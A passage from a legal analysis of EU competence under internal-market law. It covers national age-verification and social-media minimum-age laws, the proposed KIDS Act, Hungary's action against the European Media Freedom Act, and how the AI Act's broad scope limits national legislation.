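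The ruling affected the Austrian law only briefly, because Austria repealed the law when the DSA began to apply in full. But the DSA left the e-Commerce Directive's principle in place, so that principle still governs matters the DSA does not cover.

### French age checks for pornography sites

French criminal law forbids making pornography accessible to minors. To enforce this online, the French regulator Arcom can send a site a formal notice requiring it to check its users' ages. Two Czech companies, WebGroup Czech Republic and NKL Associates, challenged the decree behind these notices before the Conseil d'État, arguing that only the Czech Republic could regulate them.

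The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in Case C-188/24 on 16 June 2026. According to its press release on the judgment, *Information society services* (2026), the country-of-origin principle covers nearly any requirement for offering an online service. Sousa's summary of the case, *CJEU* (2026), adds that this includes requirements in general criminal law. France was therefore restricting the free movement of services and had to meet the conditions for an exception.

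France came much closer to meeting the conditions than Austria had. The protection of minors is part of public policy, the age checks appeared proportionate, and Arcom addresses its decisions to particular sites. The Court left the Conseil d'État to verify all this, including whether France had first asked the Czech authorities to act and notified the Commission.

A state can therefore have a general rule for everyone in its territory, as long as it applies that rule to providers in other member states one at a time and gives the home state the first chance to act. This is manageable for a few dozen pornography sites. In February 2025 French ministers issued an order listing 17 distributors, based in other EU states, that had to check users' ages. A Paris judge suspended the order that June, and the Conseil d'État restored it a month later. According to the Conseil d'État's *Pornographic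 websites*, the company that requested the suspension had not shown that the matter was urgent. The Conseil d'État did not rule on whether the order was lawful.

The publisher of XVideos has since raised a second defence, based on the DSA. It argued before the Tribunal administratif de Paris that the DSA gives the Commission alone the power to require age checks on very large platforms such as XVideos. If the courts accept this, France could order age checks on smaller foreign sites but would have to leave the most popular ones to the Commission.

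### Setting an age and binding a platform

The main dispute over national power under the DSA is now about minimum ages for social media. A national parliament may decide that 14-year-olds should not use TikTok, but it may not impose its own rules on TikTok for enforcing that decision.

In 2023, France passed a law requiring social networks to refuse users under 15 unless a parent agreed. The law never took effect. Alexandre Portier, a member of the National Assembly, later recalled that the government had not notified the bill to the Commission and that it had proved incompatible with EU law. His account appears in *Rapport fait au nom de la commission mixte paritaire* (Miller and Morin-Desailly, 2026), a joint committee's report on a later French bill.

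In July 2025 the Commission published guidelines on how to comply with Article 28 of the DSA, which requires platforms that minors can use to ensure "a high level of privacy, safety, and security" for them. This standard is very vague. The guidelines are not binding, but they serve as a "reference" for judging platforms, as Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to push online platforms to adapt their interface* reported. They also offered member states a way to act, because under them platforms should verify their users' ages where national law sets a minimum age for certain social media, provided that the national law complies with EU law.

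The Conseil d'État's *Avis sur une proposition de loi visant à protéger les mineurs* (2026), an opinion on the new French bill, explains how a state could set a minimum age for social networks under the DSA. The bill's first draft required the networks to turn away children under 15, which the Conseil d'État thought would cause difficulties under the DSA. It suggested forbidding the children to use the networks instead. Their access would then be illegal under French law, and the DSA's procedures would apply because the DSA relies on national law to define what is illegal. Users could report under-age accounts, and the authorities could order a platform to act. The Commission had said several times that states may set a minimum age as a matter of social policy but may not add duties for platforms.

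The Senate's rapporteur, Catherine Morin-Desailly, called this a "legal trick". The bill contained no penalty for the children, and the Commission would handle almost all enforcement against platforms. It also seems a stretch to treat a lawful dance video as illegal content because the viewer is 14, but the alternative was another law that France could not apply.

### How the French ban failed

The two French chambers disagreed on how broad the ban should be. The National Assembly wanted it to cover all social networks. The Senate wanted a blacklist of harmful networks and would have let children use the others with a parent's permission. The Senate's proposal followed the advice of the Conseil d'État, which had warned that a general ban might be disproportionate under the French constitution.

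France notified the Senate's version to the Commission, which sent a formal opinion in early July 2026. Munch (2026) reports in *France bans under 15 from accessing social media* that the Commission found an overlap with the DSA and wanted to limit fragmentation and prevent legal uncertainty. According to Morin-Desailly, the Commission formally objected only to the powers the bill gave Arcom. It made observations on the blacklist, but when the rapporteurs asked for details, its representative spoke of a risk without explaining the legal reason. Morin-Desailly concluded that the Commission was planning its own law and did not want detailed national systems to interfere with it.

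The chambers then agreed on a plain ban for everyone under 15, with exceptions for services such as online encyclopedias. The joint committee's chair described a choice between a legal risk under EU law and one under the constitution, and the committee chose to reduce the EU law risk.

The second risk came true within a month. In *Décision n° 2026-911 DC* (2026), published on 14 August, France's Constitutional Council accepted the aim of protecting children but struck down the ban as a disproportionate limit on their freedom of expression. The ban covered services whether or not they were dangerous, including many online games and hobby forums. It gave parents no way to allow access and took no account of a child's maturity. The Council also found a breach of privacy, because everyone, including adults, would have had to prove their age, and parliament had set no conditions for how.

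The French constitution requires parliament to regulate how people prove their age, but the DSA limits what parliament can require of the platforms that would ask for the proof. A law could perhaps satisfy both by restricting what data anyone may collect for an age check without requiring platforms to carry one out, but it would need careful drafting.

EU law only partly explains the failure. The Commission never formally rejected the blacklist, and parliament could probably have given parents a say without adding any duty for platforms. The rapporteurs gave up the more proportionate version because of an objection that the Commission had not clearly made. The Commission can still be criticised for being vague, since it had intervened in the name of legal certainty.

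Members of the joint committee also disagreed about whether the Commission should enforce such a ban. Louis Boyard, who opposed the bill, cited French sovereignty and the Commission's handling of X. Morin-Desailly feared that the Commission would be slow to act until its own rules were in place. On the other side, Arthur Delaporte, who also doubted the ban, pointed out that the EU can do far more against a large platform than any one state. The Commission's recent record gives him some support. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The EU Commission's Approach to Age Verification*, the Commission opened an investigation into Snapchat in March 2026 and in April preliminarily found that Meta had failed to keep children under 13 off Facebook and Instagram.

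### The duty to notify and the twelve-month freeze

Under a 2015 directive on technical rules, governments must notify the Commission of draft laws that regulate online services and wait at least three months before adopting them. In a recommendation of 29 April 2026, the Commission reminded governments that these requirements apply to limits on children's access to platforms. Spain was then considering a minimum age of 16 and Germany one of 14. The Court of Justice held in two older cases that if a state skips the notification, its courts may not enforce the rule against anyone.

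The Future of Privacy Forum calls the effect a "procedural impossibility", which overstates the ordinary waiting period, because France waited and then passed its law. But the directive also lets the Commission block a national draft for twelve months if it covers the same matter as an EU proposal, and the Commission made such a proposal on 17 September 2026. On 29 October, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission would use this power against overlapping national bills, according to Le Fil IA's *KIDS Act : Bruxelles veut imposer un calendrier commun aux États* (2026). The freeze would not apply to laws that France and Greece had already adopted, because their waiting periods had ended. That is of little use to France, whose ban no longer exists. Journal de l'Economie's *Réseaux sociaux pour les moins de 15 ans* (2026) reported in August that France was preparing a new text. The freeze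 could apply to that text if it needs a new notification.

Pre-emption normally begins when the EU adopts a law, but here a proposal that the Parliament and the Council may still change or reject stops the states from legislating for at least a year. The freeze is sensible because companies would otherwise build systems for national rules that might soon disappear, but it is still a considerable loss for a government that promised voters quick action.

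### The proposed EU KIDS Act

Dreyer's *Der geplante EU KIDS Act* deals with the proposed regulation of that name. Under the proposal, social networks and video platforms with risky features could not give anyone under 15 an account of their own. Parents could open a restricted account for a child of 13 or 14, limited to one hour a day. Younger children could use only specially protected video services through a parent's account. The risky features include recommendations based on profiling and contact with strangers, and the Commission could add to the list by delegated act. Every large platform has at least one of these features, so Dreyer expects the age limit to apply practically everywhere.

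The age limit is only a small part of the proposal. More than 40 articles also cover age checks and the design of games, app stores and AI chatbots. The proposal would not replace Article 28 of the DSA. *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026) describes it as adding to an already dense set of rules.

Protecting young people from harmful media was long a national task because it meant judging content, which is a matter of culture, where the EU may only support the member states. The KIDS Act mostly regulates how services work, such as their default settings and notifications. Dreyer argues that this shift from content to design allows the Commission to rely on Article 114. The EU would then take over the law on child-friendly design for many digital services, and member states would have few ways to deviate from it.

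A challenge to the legal basis would probably fail. A critic could argue that the market is a pretext, because the European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act* puts protecting minors first among its aims and upholding the digital single market second. But the tobacco ruling allows a market law to have such aims, and several states have adopted or announced different age rules that could hamper trade.

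Subsidiarity is a closer question, and the answer differs between parts of the proposal. The design duties are easy to justify at EU level because no platform can sensibly build 27 versions of its recommendation system. Under *Google Ireland*, another member state also could not impose its own version by general law on a company based in Dublin. The technical rules for checking ages are easy to justify for the same reasons.

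The EU-wide minimum age itself is much harder to justify. Once a platform can reliably check ages, applying 14 in one country and 16 in another takes little extra work. The platform must also know where the child lives, but it already needs to know this for the GDPR's ages of consent, which vary by country and which the KIDS Act would leave unchanged. National parliaments can also reasonably differ on when a child is ready for social media, because that is a question about upbringing. The Commission itself did not find the age easy to settle. Stanciuc (2026), in *The Commission unveils its EU Kids Act on Thursday*, reported three days before the announcement that both 13 and 15 were still under consideration.

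Regnier responds that separate ages and rules would become almost impossible to manage and would leave everyone without protection. This argument is convincing for rules on what platforms must build, but less so for a single age limit. A common age would help parents who move between countries and make it harder for children to get around a limit by claiming to live elsewhere. Whether these benefits justify overruling a parliament that wants a limit of 16 is a political judgment.

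The Commission's own expert panel had suggested a compromise. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *Publication of the report from the European Commission's Special Panel*, it favoured an EU-wide restriction but also wanted member states to add their own limits for adolescents above 13. The EU age limit would then be a minimum standard, while platforms' duties would remain the same across the EU. The Parliament and the Council could still write this compromise into the KIDS Act, which both must approve.

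## The European Media Freedom Act: Hungary's challenge on every ground

The proposed KIDS Act mostly regulates the design of online services, which makes it easier to base on Article 114. The European Media Freedom Act of 2024 has the same legal basis, but it regulates newspapers and broadcasters themselves, which many governments see as cultural policy and therefore a national responsibility. On 10 July 2024 Hungary asked the Court of Justice to annul the act (C-486/24). Its application raises conferral, subsidiarity, proportionality and legal certainty, as well as national security.

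### What the act does and what Hungary attacked

The European Parliament approved the act in March 2024 by 464 votes to 92, with 65 abstentions, as Eunews (2024) reported. In the Council, only Hungary voted against it. Most of the act has applied since August 2025.

The European Parliament and Council's *European Media Freedom Act* (2024) places most of its duties on governments. Hungary wants the Court to annul the whole act or, failing that, the provisions in the table below. The grounds come from the notice of the action, the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-486/24* (2024).

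| Provision | What it requires | Hungary's main grounds |
|---|---|---|
| Article 4 | States may not force journalists to reveal sources or put spyware on their devices, except under strict conditions | Culture, criminal law, national security, legal certainty |
| Article 5 | States must keep public broadcasters independent, appoint their managers by open procedures and fund them adequately | Culture, social policy, national power to fund public broadcasting, legal certainty |
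| Article 6 | Media companies must disclose their owners, and news providers must protect editorial decisions | Culture, freedom to provide services, proportionality, legal certainty |
| Article 7 | States must give their media regulators enough staff, money and powers | Proportionality, legal certainty |
| Rules on the European Board for Media Services | National regulators advise and coordinate through a common board | Culture, proportionality |
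| Articles 21 to 23 | States must justify measures that affect the media, and must assess whether large media mergers harm pluralism | Culture, free movement of capital, subsidiarity, proportionality, legal certainty |
| Article 25 | Public bodies must award advertising by fair, published criteria and disclose what they spend | Subsidiarity, proportionality, legal certainty |

The list leaves out the rules on large online platforms. Under Article 18, a very large platform must normally give a media company its reasons, and 24 hours to reply, before suspending the company's content for breaking the platform's terms. Article 18 takes little power from the member states, because the DSA had already removed most of what they had over platforms.

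### Market law or cultural law

Hungary's first plea is that the act has no proper legal basis. Under Article 167 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU, the EU may support culture with incentive measures, "excluding any harmonisation" of national laws. Hungary argues that media services are both cultural and economic, and that the act does not govern their economic side. In its view, the true aim is to promote democracy and the rule of law, for which Article 114 gives the EU no power. Hungary also relies on the rule from the tobacco case that differences between national laws are not enough to justify using Article 114, and says the act does not show which obstacles to trade it would remove.

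The ban on harmonising culture is narrower than Hungary suggests, because it limits only what the EU can do under Article 167. The same article requires the EU to take culture into account when it uses its other powers, which only makes sense if those powers can affect culture. The EU has coordinated national television laws, including quotas for European programmes, since 1989 under its power to regulate cross-border services.

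A judgment of December 2025 on French book prices also gives Hungary little help. To preserve cultural diversity, France makes retailers charge at least €3 to deliver book orders worth less than €35. The Court held that two EU directives did not apply, because measures that promote cultural diversity fall outside their scope (Cole, 2026, *Recent Rulings from the CJEU and the ECtHR Impacting Audiovisual Media Services*). But it still tested the charge against the treaty rules on free movement of goods, so a cultural purpose does not take a national measure out of EU market law altogether.

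Whether the Media Freedom Act is really a market law is a harder question, and other governments asked it too. They discussed the legal basis in a Council working party in April 2023. According to Agence Europe's *Legal basis of Media Freedom Act is appropriate*, the Council's Legal Service advised that Article 114 was justified, provided that the text specified how certain provisions would improve the internal market. Its examples were the rules on public media and on media concentration, both of which Hungary later challenged. The act's preamble does include such reasoning, for instance that political interference in public media can distort competition.

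The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group based in Berlin, has published a fuller defence, *Third Party Observations to the Case C-486/24* (2026). It is an unofficial brief because the Court does not accept submissions from outside groups in such cases, as Liberties' *How Amicus Briefs Can Help EU Judges* explains. Liberties points to two effects on the market: political interference has driven some media companies out of certain countries, and outlets that depend on state money compete unfairly with those that do not.

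These are the kinds of obstacle and distortion that the tobacco ruling requires. They fit the rules on state advertising and mergers well. A foreign publisher considering buying a Hungarian newspaper would want to know whether ministries will advertise only in rival papers. They fit the protection of sources less well, because that protection matters to a journalist whether or not the newspaper does business abroad.

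The brief also argues that a free and fair market depends on democratic conditions, including media freedom. That may well be true, but by that reasoning Article 114 could also support EU rules on election campaigns or the appointment of judges, and the limits the Court set in 2000 would restrict very little. Liberties itself accepts that safeguarding media freedom is not a core objective of Article 114.

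The act as a whole probably has enough to do with the market to survive this plea, since a genuine market law may also pursue other aims. But it lets states keep stricter rules, an awkward feature it shares with the tobacco directive. Publishers will therefore still face different national laws on mergers and ownership, though Article 21 requires states to justify measures that could affect the media's independence.

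### Subsidiarity when the government is the problem

In its second plea, Hungary claims that member states can regulate these matters at national, regional or local level and already do so adequately. Hungary's own record is poor evidence for this. In February 2026 the Court held that Hungary had breached EU telecoms law and the Charter in its treatment of Klubrádió, a commercial radio station that lost its frequency in 2021. Cole recounts that one reason the authorities gave for rejecting the station's new bid was a five-minute discrepancy in the length of a single programme.

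The Klubrádió judgment can support either side. Existing EU law was enough to rule against Hungary, so one could argue that the EU did not need another act. But the telecoms rules used in the case applied because it concerned a radio frequency, and they would not have helped a newspaper that lost its state advertising. The ruling also came five years after the station went off the air.

The deeper difficulty is that the subsidiarity test, as worded, concerns whether the member states can sufficiently achieve an aim. Hungary could have protected its media, and its critics complain that it chose not to. In 2018, for example, owners close to the governing party, Fidesz, handed more than 400 media outlets to a single foundation, and the government exempted the deal from merger review, although Hungary had authorities that could have examined it.

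If unwillingness counts as inability, the EU can act whenever a government prefers a different policy, and subsidiarity does not protect governments that disagree with the majority. Otherwise, a foreign publisher shut out of a market by political favouritism has to rely on the government that shut it out. Article 7 of the Treaty on European Union provides a separate procedure for states that seriously breach the EU's values, but the other governments must agree unanimously that such a breach exists. Liberties answers critics who prefer this procedure by arguing that it does not stop the EU from passing laws to prevent breaches. That is correct, but any such law still needs its own legal basis.

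### A regulation that works much like a directive

Hungary also objects to the form of the act, arguing that a regulation, unlike a directive, removes the member states' power to legislate and allows them only to adopt stricter rules. But adopting stricter rules is a way of legislating, which weakens the objection. The act provides for minimum harmonisation on the rights of the media, mergers and state advertising, so a state may adopt more detailed or stricter rules in these areas if they protect pluralism or editorial independence better.

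Many of the act's articles are written like a directive, so the states still have to pass laws to implement them. This can be slow. In Poland, the government that took office in December 2023 needed almost two years to present a media bill implementing the act, and by June 2026 parliament had not scheduled it for debate, as Anna Wójcik describes in Verfassungsblog's *Learning from Poland’s Imperfect Reform* (2026). Choosing a regulation rather than a directive matters most for duties clear enough for a court to apply directly, such as the ban on forcing journalists to name their sources.

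Under Viktor Orbán, Hungary's justice ministry called the act excessive and said it showed Brussels's centralising ambitions, according to Mertek (2026), which accuses the Orbán government of sabotaging the act. The ministry was replying to an information request from the Hungarian media research group Mérték. The act's text gives the ministry's claim only limited support. The European Board for Media Services consists of members from the national regulators, and the Commission attends without a vote. A national authority reviewing a merger that may affect the internal market must consult the board and take "utmost account" of its opinion, but the authority still makes the decision.

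The act took power from governments, which can no longer fill the top jobs in public broadcasting as they please, spend advertising budgets on friendly newspapers or approve a large media merger without assessing its effect on pluralism. The Commission gained little of that power. It enforces the act mainly through ordinary infringement procedures, and it opened the first one under the act in December 2025, against Hungary, according to a Eunews headline (2026).

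### Objections from Germany and France

Only Hungary's government voted against the act, but in late 2022 the German Bundesrat and the French Senate both sent reasoned opinions against the proposal and doubted its legal basis. Liberties' statement that no other EU country has subscribed to Hungary's legal position is therefore too sweeping.

In Germany, broadcasting is a matter for the regional states, and the Constitutional Court requires broadcasters and their supervisors to keep their distance from government. On this view the Commission is also a government, and the Bundesrat feared that it would gain influence over media supervision through the new board, for which it was to provide the secretariat. The Bundesrat also saw no need for EU rules on the press, which German law leaves largely free of state supervision.

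The French Senate considered most media markets to be national, because language and habit lead people to follow media from their own country. It also saw a conflict with the French press law of 1881, which makes the head of a publication legally liable for what it prints. The Commission's draft would have protected individual editorial decisions from the owner's influence. The objection is fair, because a publisher could then be held liable for an article they had no power to stop.

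The final text addresses some of these objections. Editors must be free to decide within the editorial line that the media company has set, and the board's secretariat takes instructions only from the board. As with the GDPR, the reasoned opinions fell far short of the threshold for a yellow card, and the objectors gained more from the negotiations that followed, although they did not get a different legal basis.

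The Bundesrat's objections are relevant to Hungary's case because the Court has to decide whether the EU had the power to pass the act, whatever Hungary's motives for challenging it. Nobody can plausibly accuse the Bundesrat of wanting to control the press. The German experience also makes the subsidiarity question harder, because a federal state with working safeguards has to adapt its system due to failures elsewhere. But since the Court's 2015 ruling against Estonia, a state cannot win a subsidiarity case by showing that its own arrangements are better than most.

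### Terms without definitions

In its third plea, Hungary argues that the act does not define its basic concepts, and that some of them could never be defined uniformly. As a result, it says, states cannot tell what they have to change, and criminal proceedings in particular become uncertain.

Parts of the act are precise. It defines state advertising and intrusive surveillance software, and it ties the use of such software to listed offences or minimum levels of punishment. Other parts are as vague as Hungary says. The act does not define media pluralism, although merger reviews depend on the concept. It also requires "adequate, sustainable and predictable" funding for public broadcasters, a standard that a government could claim to meet with almost any budget.

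The act's loose wording seems unlikely to get it annulled. The Charter requires respect for the "pluralism of the media" without defining it, and courts decide what such terms mean case by case. Legal certainty also protects people and companies more strictly than governments, above all when a person or company faces a penalty.

Courts can protect media companies from penalties under unclear rules without annulling an EU law. In June 2025, the Court of Justice ruled on fines against two Greek news sites for broadcasts that violated human dignity. EU law required Greece to hold internet broadcasters to the same standard as others, but Greek law did not clearly cover them. According to Cole, the Court held that Greece had breached EU law and could not penalise the sites. An unclear duty in the Media Freedom Act could have the same outcome, in which the state has to amend its law and cannot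 fine anyone until it does.

Hungary's argument about criminal investigations is stronger. Article 4 protects media companies, their editorial staff, and people whose regular or professional contact with them might reveal a source. A police officer who wants to search the phone of a journalist's partner or a freelance translator has to work out whether that person is covered, and a mistake could endanger the evidence. National law can reduce this risk by naming the protected groups, as long as it still covers everyone Article 4 protects.

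### Spyware and national security

Hungary also disputes the EU's power to adopt Article 4. It argues that the EU has no ordinary legislative power over national security, and none over criminal matters under Article 114, the Act's legal basis. The treaties cover criminal procedure and criminal offences separately, in Articles 82 and 83. On most such matters, these articles allow the EU to set only minimum rules, by directive. They also let a single government suspend negotiations if a draft threatens basic features of its justice system, a safeguard that Article 114 lacks.

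Under the act, authorities may use spyware against journalists only case by case. According to EUbusiness, the main conditions are that a judicial authority approves the use and that the investigation concerns a serious crime. An independent authority may give the approval instead, and in an emergency it may do so after the spyware has been used. Authorities must also show that less intrusive measures would not be enough.

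The data retention cases leave this question open, because EU law applied there only because states gave orders to phone companies. In March 2026 Ćapeta advised in an Estonian case that EU telecoms law covers rules on Huawei equipment in phone networks, even though Estonia had adopted them for security reasons. But those rules also bound companies. An agency that secretly installs spyware on a reporter's phone gives no order to anyone, so if it acts for national security, Hungary's argument is stronger than the French government's was over data retention.

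One answer is that the Court focused on companies partly because of the wording of the ePrivacy Directive, and a new law can have a wider scope if the treaties allow. A newspaper whose sources fear surveillance will find it harder to do its work, and so to offer its service in the internal market. But this reasoning would let the EU set limits for intelligence services on the ground that they affect a business, which goes much further than the roaming caps.

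The legislature left it unclear whether Article 4 exempts national security. In 2023 the governments in the Council, with France pushing hard, wanted the article to leave their responsibility for national security untouched. The final text provides only that the article respects the states' responsibilities under the treaties. A government can read this as an exemption, while a journalist can argue that it only restates what was already obvious.

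Some defenders of press freedom dislike Article 4 for the opposite reason. Kermer (2024) argues in *Article 4 of the European media freedom act* that the provision "essentially legalises" spyware, because it sets conditions for surveillance that the EU could have banned. His criticism is persuasive for states that had stricter rules or no rules permitting spyware, though they may keep or adopt stronger protection. Even permissive conditions would add a limit in a state such as Hungary, where the European Parliament found that the authorities had used Pegasus spyware against journalists for political purposes.

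Hungary's fallback request matters most here. If the Court found that the EU had no power to regulate spyware, it could annul Article 4, or part of it, and leave the rest of the act in force. The act's articles are much easier to separate than those of the tobacco directive.

### The case after Hungary's change of government

Orbán lost the election of April 2026, and a government under Péter Magyar took office in May. On 23 June the new parliament passed its first media law, which reorganises public broadcasting and the media regulator. The International Press Institute's statement *Hungary* (2026) welcomed the law as apparently in line with key elements of the European Media Freedom Act, though parliament had rushed it through without public consultation. The government promised a fuller bill for the autumn.

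*Comprehensive structural reform of public service broadcasting* (Sorbán, 2026) points out that the new law expressly accepts the Media Freedom Act. The law may also test the act, because it ended the terms of the Media Council's members and the managers of public broadcasting early, while Article 5 allows the early dismissal of such managers only in exceptional cases. The new government can reply that it is dismantling a captured system, but the act protects managers from every government, including a reforming one. Sorbán notes that the Commission and the board are still monitoring whether the Hungarian changes comply.

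Sorbán mentioned Hungary's court action in July 2026 but reported no hearing, Advocate General's opinion, judgment or withdrawal. A ruling of 21 May 2026 in a dispute between Orbán and the news site 24.hu dealt with the act only in passing. It held that Article 3, on the public's access to independent media, does not cover disputes over press corrections from before 8 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit concerning temporal scope of Article 3 of European Media Freedom Act*.

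The Magyar government has dropped two other actions, over EU military aid to Ukraine, which the General Court closed in November 2026, according to the Russian legal news agency RAPSI. Withdrawing the media freedom case too would be consistent, since Hungary is now asking the Court to annul an act that Hungarian law accepts.

A withdrawal would end the case before the Court decided whether Article 114 can support rules on public broadcasters and journalists' sources, or whether the EU may restrict intelligence services when they act without a company's help. Other governments can no longer bring their own actions because the two-month deadline has passed. But a publisher that objects to disclosing its owners could still challenge the act's validity before a national court, which could refer the question to the Court of Justice, as the High Court in London did in the phone operators' case.

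## The AI Act: one rulebook and the loss of national power to legislate

Hungary's case against the Media Freedom Act is mostly about duties that the EU imposed. The AI Act of 2024 puts strict rules on a small share of AI systems and leaves most of the others alone, but it also restricts what national parliaments may do about the ones it leaves alone. Member states arguably lost more power over those systems than over the ones the Act strictly regulates.

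### Risk tiers and a double legal basis

The Commission proposed the Act on 21 April 2021, after repeated requests from the European Parliament and the European Council, according to EU Monitor's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021). The final text sorts AI systems by risk:

| Tier | Examples | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Social scoring, reading the emotions of workers or pupils | A ban, with some exceptions |
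| High risk | Software that ranks job applicants or marks exams | Risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and a check before sale |
| Limited risk | Chatbots, deepfakes | Telling people that they are dealing with AI |
| Minimal risk | Spam filters, AI in video games | Almost none |

During negotiations, the Parliament and the Council added separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and include those behind chatbots.

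Most of the Act rests on Article 114, on the internal market. The European Commission accepted in its *Impact Assessment* (2021) that limits on live facial recognition by the police were "unrelated to the functioning of the internal market", so the Act also uses Article 16, on personal data. As a result, most of the Act's limits on police use do not bind Ireland and Denmark where their opt-outs from parts of EU police and justice law apply.

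### How much fragmentation there was in 2021

Since the tobacco ruling, the EU has had to show more than differences between national laws. Obstacles to trade must exist or be likely. The Commission's list of national measures was rather thin:

- Denmark had launched a prototype of a data ethics seal, and Malta had a voluntary certification scheme.
- Finland had issued recommendations for self-regulation, Spain was adopting an ethics code, and Italy was planning certificates for ethically developed AI.
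- Germany's Data Ethics Commission, an advisory body, had called for five levels of regulation, from no rules to a complete ban.
- Belgium, the Netherlands, Portugal and Sweden were considering whether they needed binding laws.

None of these measures kept an AI product off a national market. A Danish seal does not stop anyone from selling software in Denmark. France has had a binding law since 2016 that requires public bodies to explain decisions based on algorithms. *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2021) uses it as an example, but the law governs how French authorities treat French citizens, so it hardly affects trade.

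The Commission's case therefore depended on a forecast, as it had for the roaming caps. It was much weaker than it had been for the Digital Services Act, when Germany and Austria had already passed laws. The forecast was still reasonable. Fourteen governments had acknowledged the risk of fragmentation in a joint paper, and according to the Commission all member states supported coordinated EU action. The Commission also expected some companies to move to the state with the lightest rules, which might lead other states to restrict access to their markets, though it gave no example of this.

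The Commission did say that fragmentation would harm small companies. A large company can spread the cost of 27 sets of rules over its sales, while a small one may stay out of foreign markets altogether. This is the kind of specific reason Ćapeta wants for subsidiarity, but the Act itself does not include it. *Recital 176*, the Act's statement on subsidiarity, lists the Act's aims and repeats the treaty's wording on subsidiarity. On proportionality, it only asserts that the Act does not go beyond what is necessary.

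The Commission's reasons also fit some AI systems better than others. Recruitment software crosses borders easily, so common rules help the companies that sell it. A system that a Dutch city builds to decide which welfare claimants to inspect may never be used elsewhere. The Commission argued that AI relies on large and varied datasets and can be part of any product in free circulation, but this has little bearing on a system used in only one city.

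National parliaments raised few objections. The Portuguese Parliament sent the Council an opinion on subsidiarity and proportionality in July 2021, and a few other chambers, including the German Bundesrat, sent comments. The objections fell far short of the threshold for a yellow card. One likely reason is that hardly any parliament had an AI law that the Act would displace. Parliaments did stand to lose the power to pass one later, but that is easy to miss in a long text about product safety.

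### Five options and their costs

The Commission compared five options:

| Option | What the EU would do | Estimated compliance and administrative costs by 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label | Up to €3 billion, all voluntary |
| 2 | Pass separate rules for particular uses or sectors | No estimate |
| 3 | Set binding rules for high-risk systems | €100 million to €500 million |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other systems to option 3 | As for option 3, plus voluntary costs, up to €3 billion in all |
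| 4 | Set binding rules for all AI systems | About €3 billion |

Checking that systems complied would cost roughly another €100 million under options 3 and 3+, and between €1 billion and €3 billion under option 4.

The European Commission chose option 3+. Its *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) argues that the option's risk tiers make it proportionate, because the heavy duties apply only to systems likely to pose high risks, which it estimates at 5% to 15% of all AI applications.

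The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, gave a much higher figure in 2021, claiming that the Act would add 17% to all AI spending and cost the European economy more than €30 billion by 2025. CEPS (2021), a Brussels research institute that had worked on the cost study for the Commission, replied that the think tank had misused the study's figures by applying an upper estimate to all AI systems and ignoring the work that companies would do anyway.

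CEPS was right about the total, but small firms face a real burden that does not show in the averages. For a high-risk system costing €170,000, the Commission expected €6,000 to €7,000 in compliance costs and €3,000 to €7,500 for the conformity check, together 5% to 9% of the system's price. The Commission also reported that firms with fewer than ten employees produce an average of €69,000 in value added a year, so these costs for a single system could take up to a fifth of that. The estimates leave out human oversight, which the system's users pay for, and they predate the rules on general-purpose models.

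A court would probably accept the choice under the "manifestly inappropriate" standard from *Vodafone*. But proportionality under Article 5(4) also concerns how much the EU leaves to the states, and none of the five options explicitly combined EU rules for high-risk systems with national freedom to regulate the rest. Option 2 came closest, since states could have legislated wherever the EU had not. The Commission objected to divergent national rules in general but made much less effort to show that divergent rules for low-risk systems would do serious harm.

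The Commission also promised legal certainty. Because the Act is a regulation, companies can rely on its text directly in every member state. In a survey that the Commission cited, 69% of companies named the need for new laws as an obstacle to using AI. But the duties for high-risk systems are broad, and companies will learn what they mean in practice mainly from technical standards. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write these standards. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius objected that the two bodies had no experience with fundamental rights.

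### How recital 1 limits national law

The first recital has the greatest consequences for national parliaments. In the 2021 version, available in EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2021)206* (2021), the Act ensures that AI products and services can move freely across borders, "thus preventing Member States from imposing restrictions on the development, marketing" and use of AI systems, unless the Act explicitly authorises such restrictions. The final text keeps this rule.

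A recital does not bind anyone by itself, but courts use it to interpret the articles. Article 1 of the Act lays down harmonised rules for the sale and use of "AI systems" and does not limit that term to high-risk systems. To decide what states may still regulate, a court has to work out which field the EU law occupies. Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius concluded that the field is all AI systems, although nearly all of the Act's duties apply to only a small part of it.

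They found this very unusual because EU product laws do not normally harmonise matters on which they set no requirements. For example, a law on toy safety leaves states free to regulate furniture. The Commission estimates that at least 85% of AI applications are not high-risk, so the Act could prevent states from restricting many systems that it barely regulates.

The two scholars distinguished between selling an AI system and using it. They considered sales fully harmonised, so a state that wanted to limit the carbon footprint of AI systems on its market, or require them to be accessible to disabled people, would need one of the narrow exceptions in Article 114. The position on use was much less clear, because earlier EU product laws of this type had never placed duties on users after installation.

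In 2016 the Court interpreted a directive on tobacco packaging as harmonising only certain aspects of packaging, based on explicit wording in its text, which left states free to regulate the others. The 2021 AI proposal had no such wording for AI systems in general, so even the French law on algorithms in public bodies seemed at risk. Even if the Court found that states could still regulate the use of AI, companies could challenge the national rules as restrictions on free movement, and the state would have to justify them.

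Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius argue that the result is a "cliff edge" between high-risk systems with many rules and other systems with practically none. They warn that the Act might "contribute to deregulation more than it raises the regulatory bar".

The Parliament and the Council dealt with some of these problems. They narrowed the definition of AI, which had covered statistical methods in general. They also stated that the Act's transparency duties do not affect those that national law places on users of AI, which should protect the French law. They added an exception for workers. But they kept recital 1 and the broad scope.

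*Legal Imaginations of the AI Act*, a 2026 article in the Common Market Law Review, comes to a similar conclusion about the Act as adopted. It calls the Act a "constitutional oddity" that occupies nearly the whole policy space of AI systems while imposing duties on only a fraction of them. The article criticises the tendency to discuss the Act as a set of safety rules when its main effect is probably to displace national rules, and argues that an honest debate about the Act's future has to start with that effect. It does not object to harmonisation as such.

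### The case for a single rulebook

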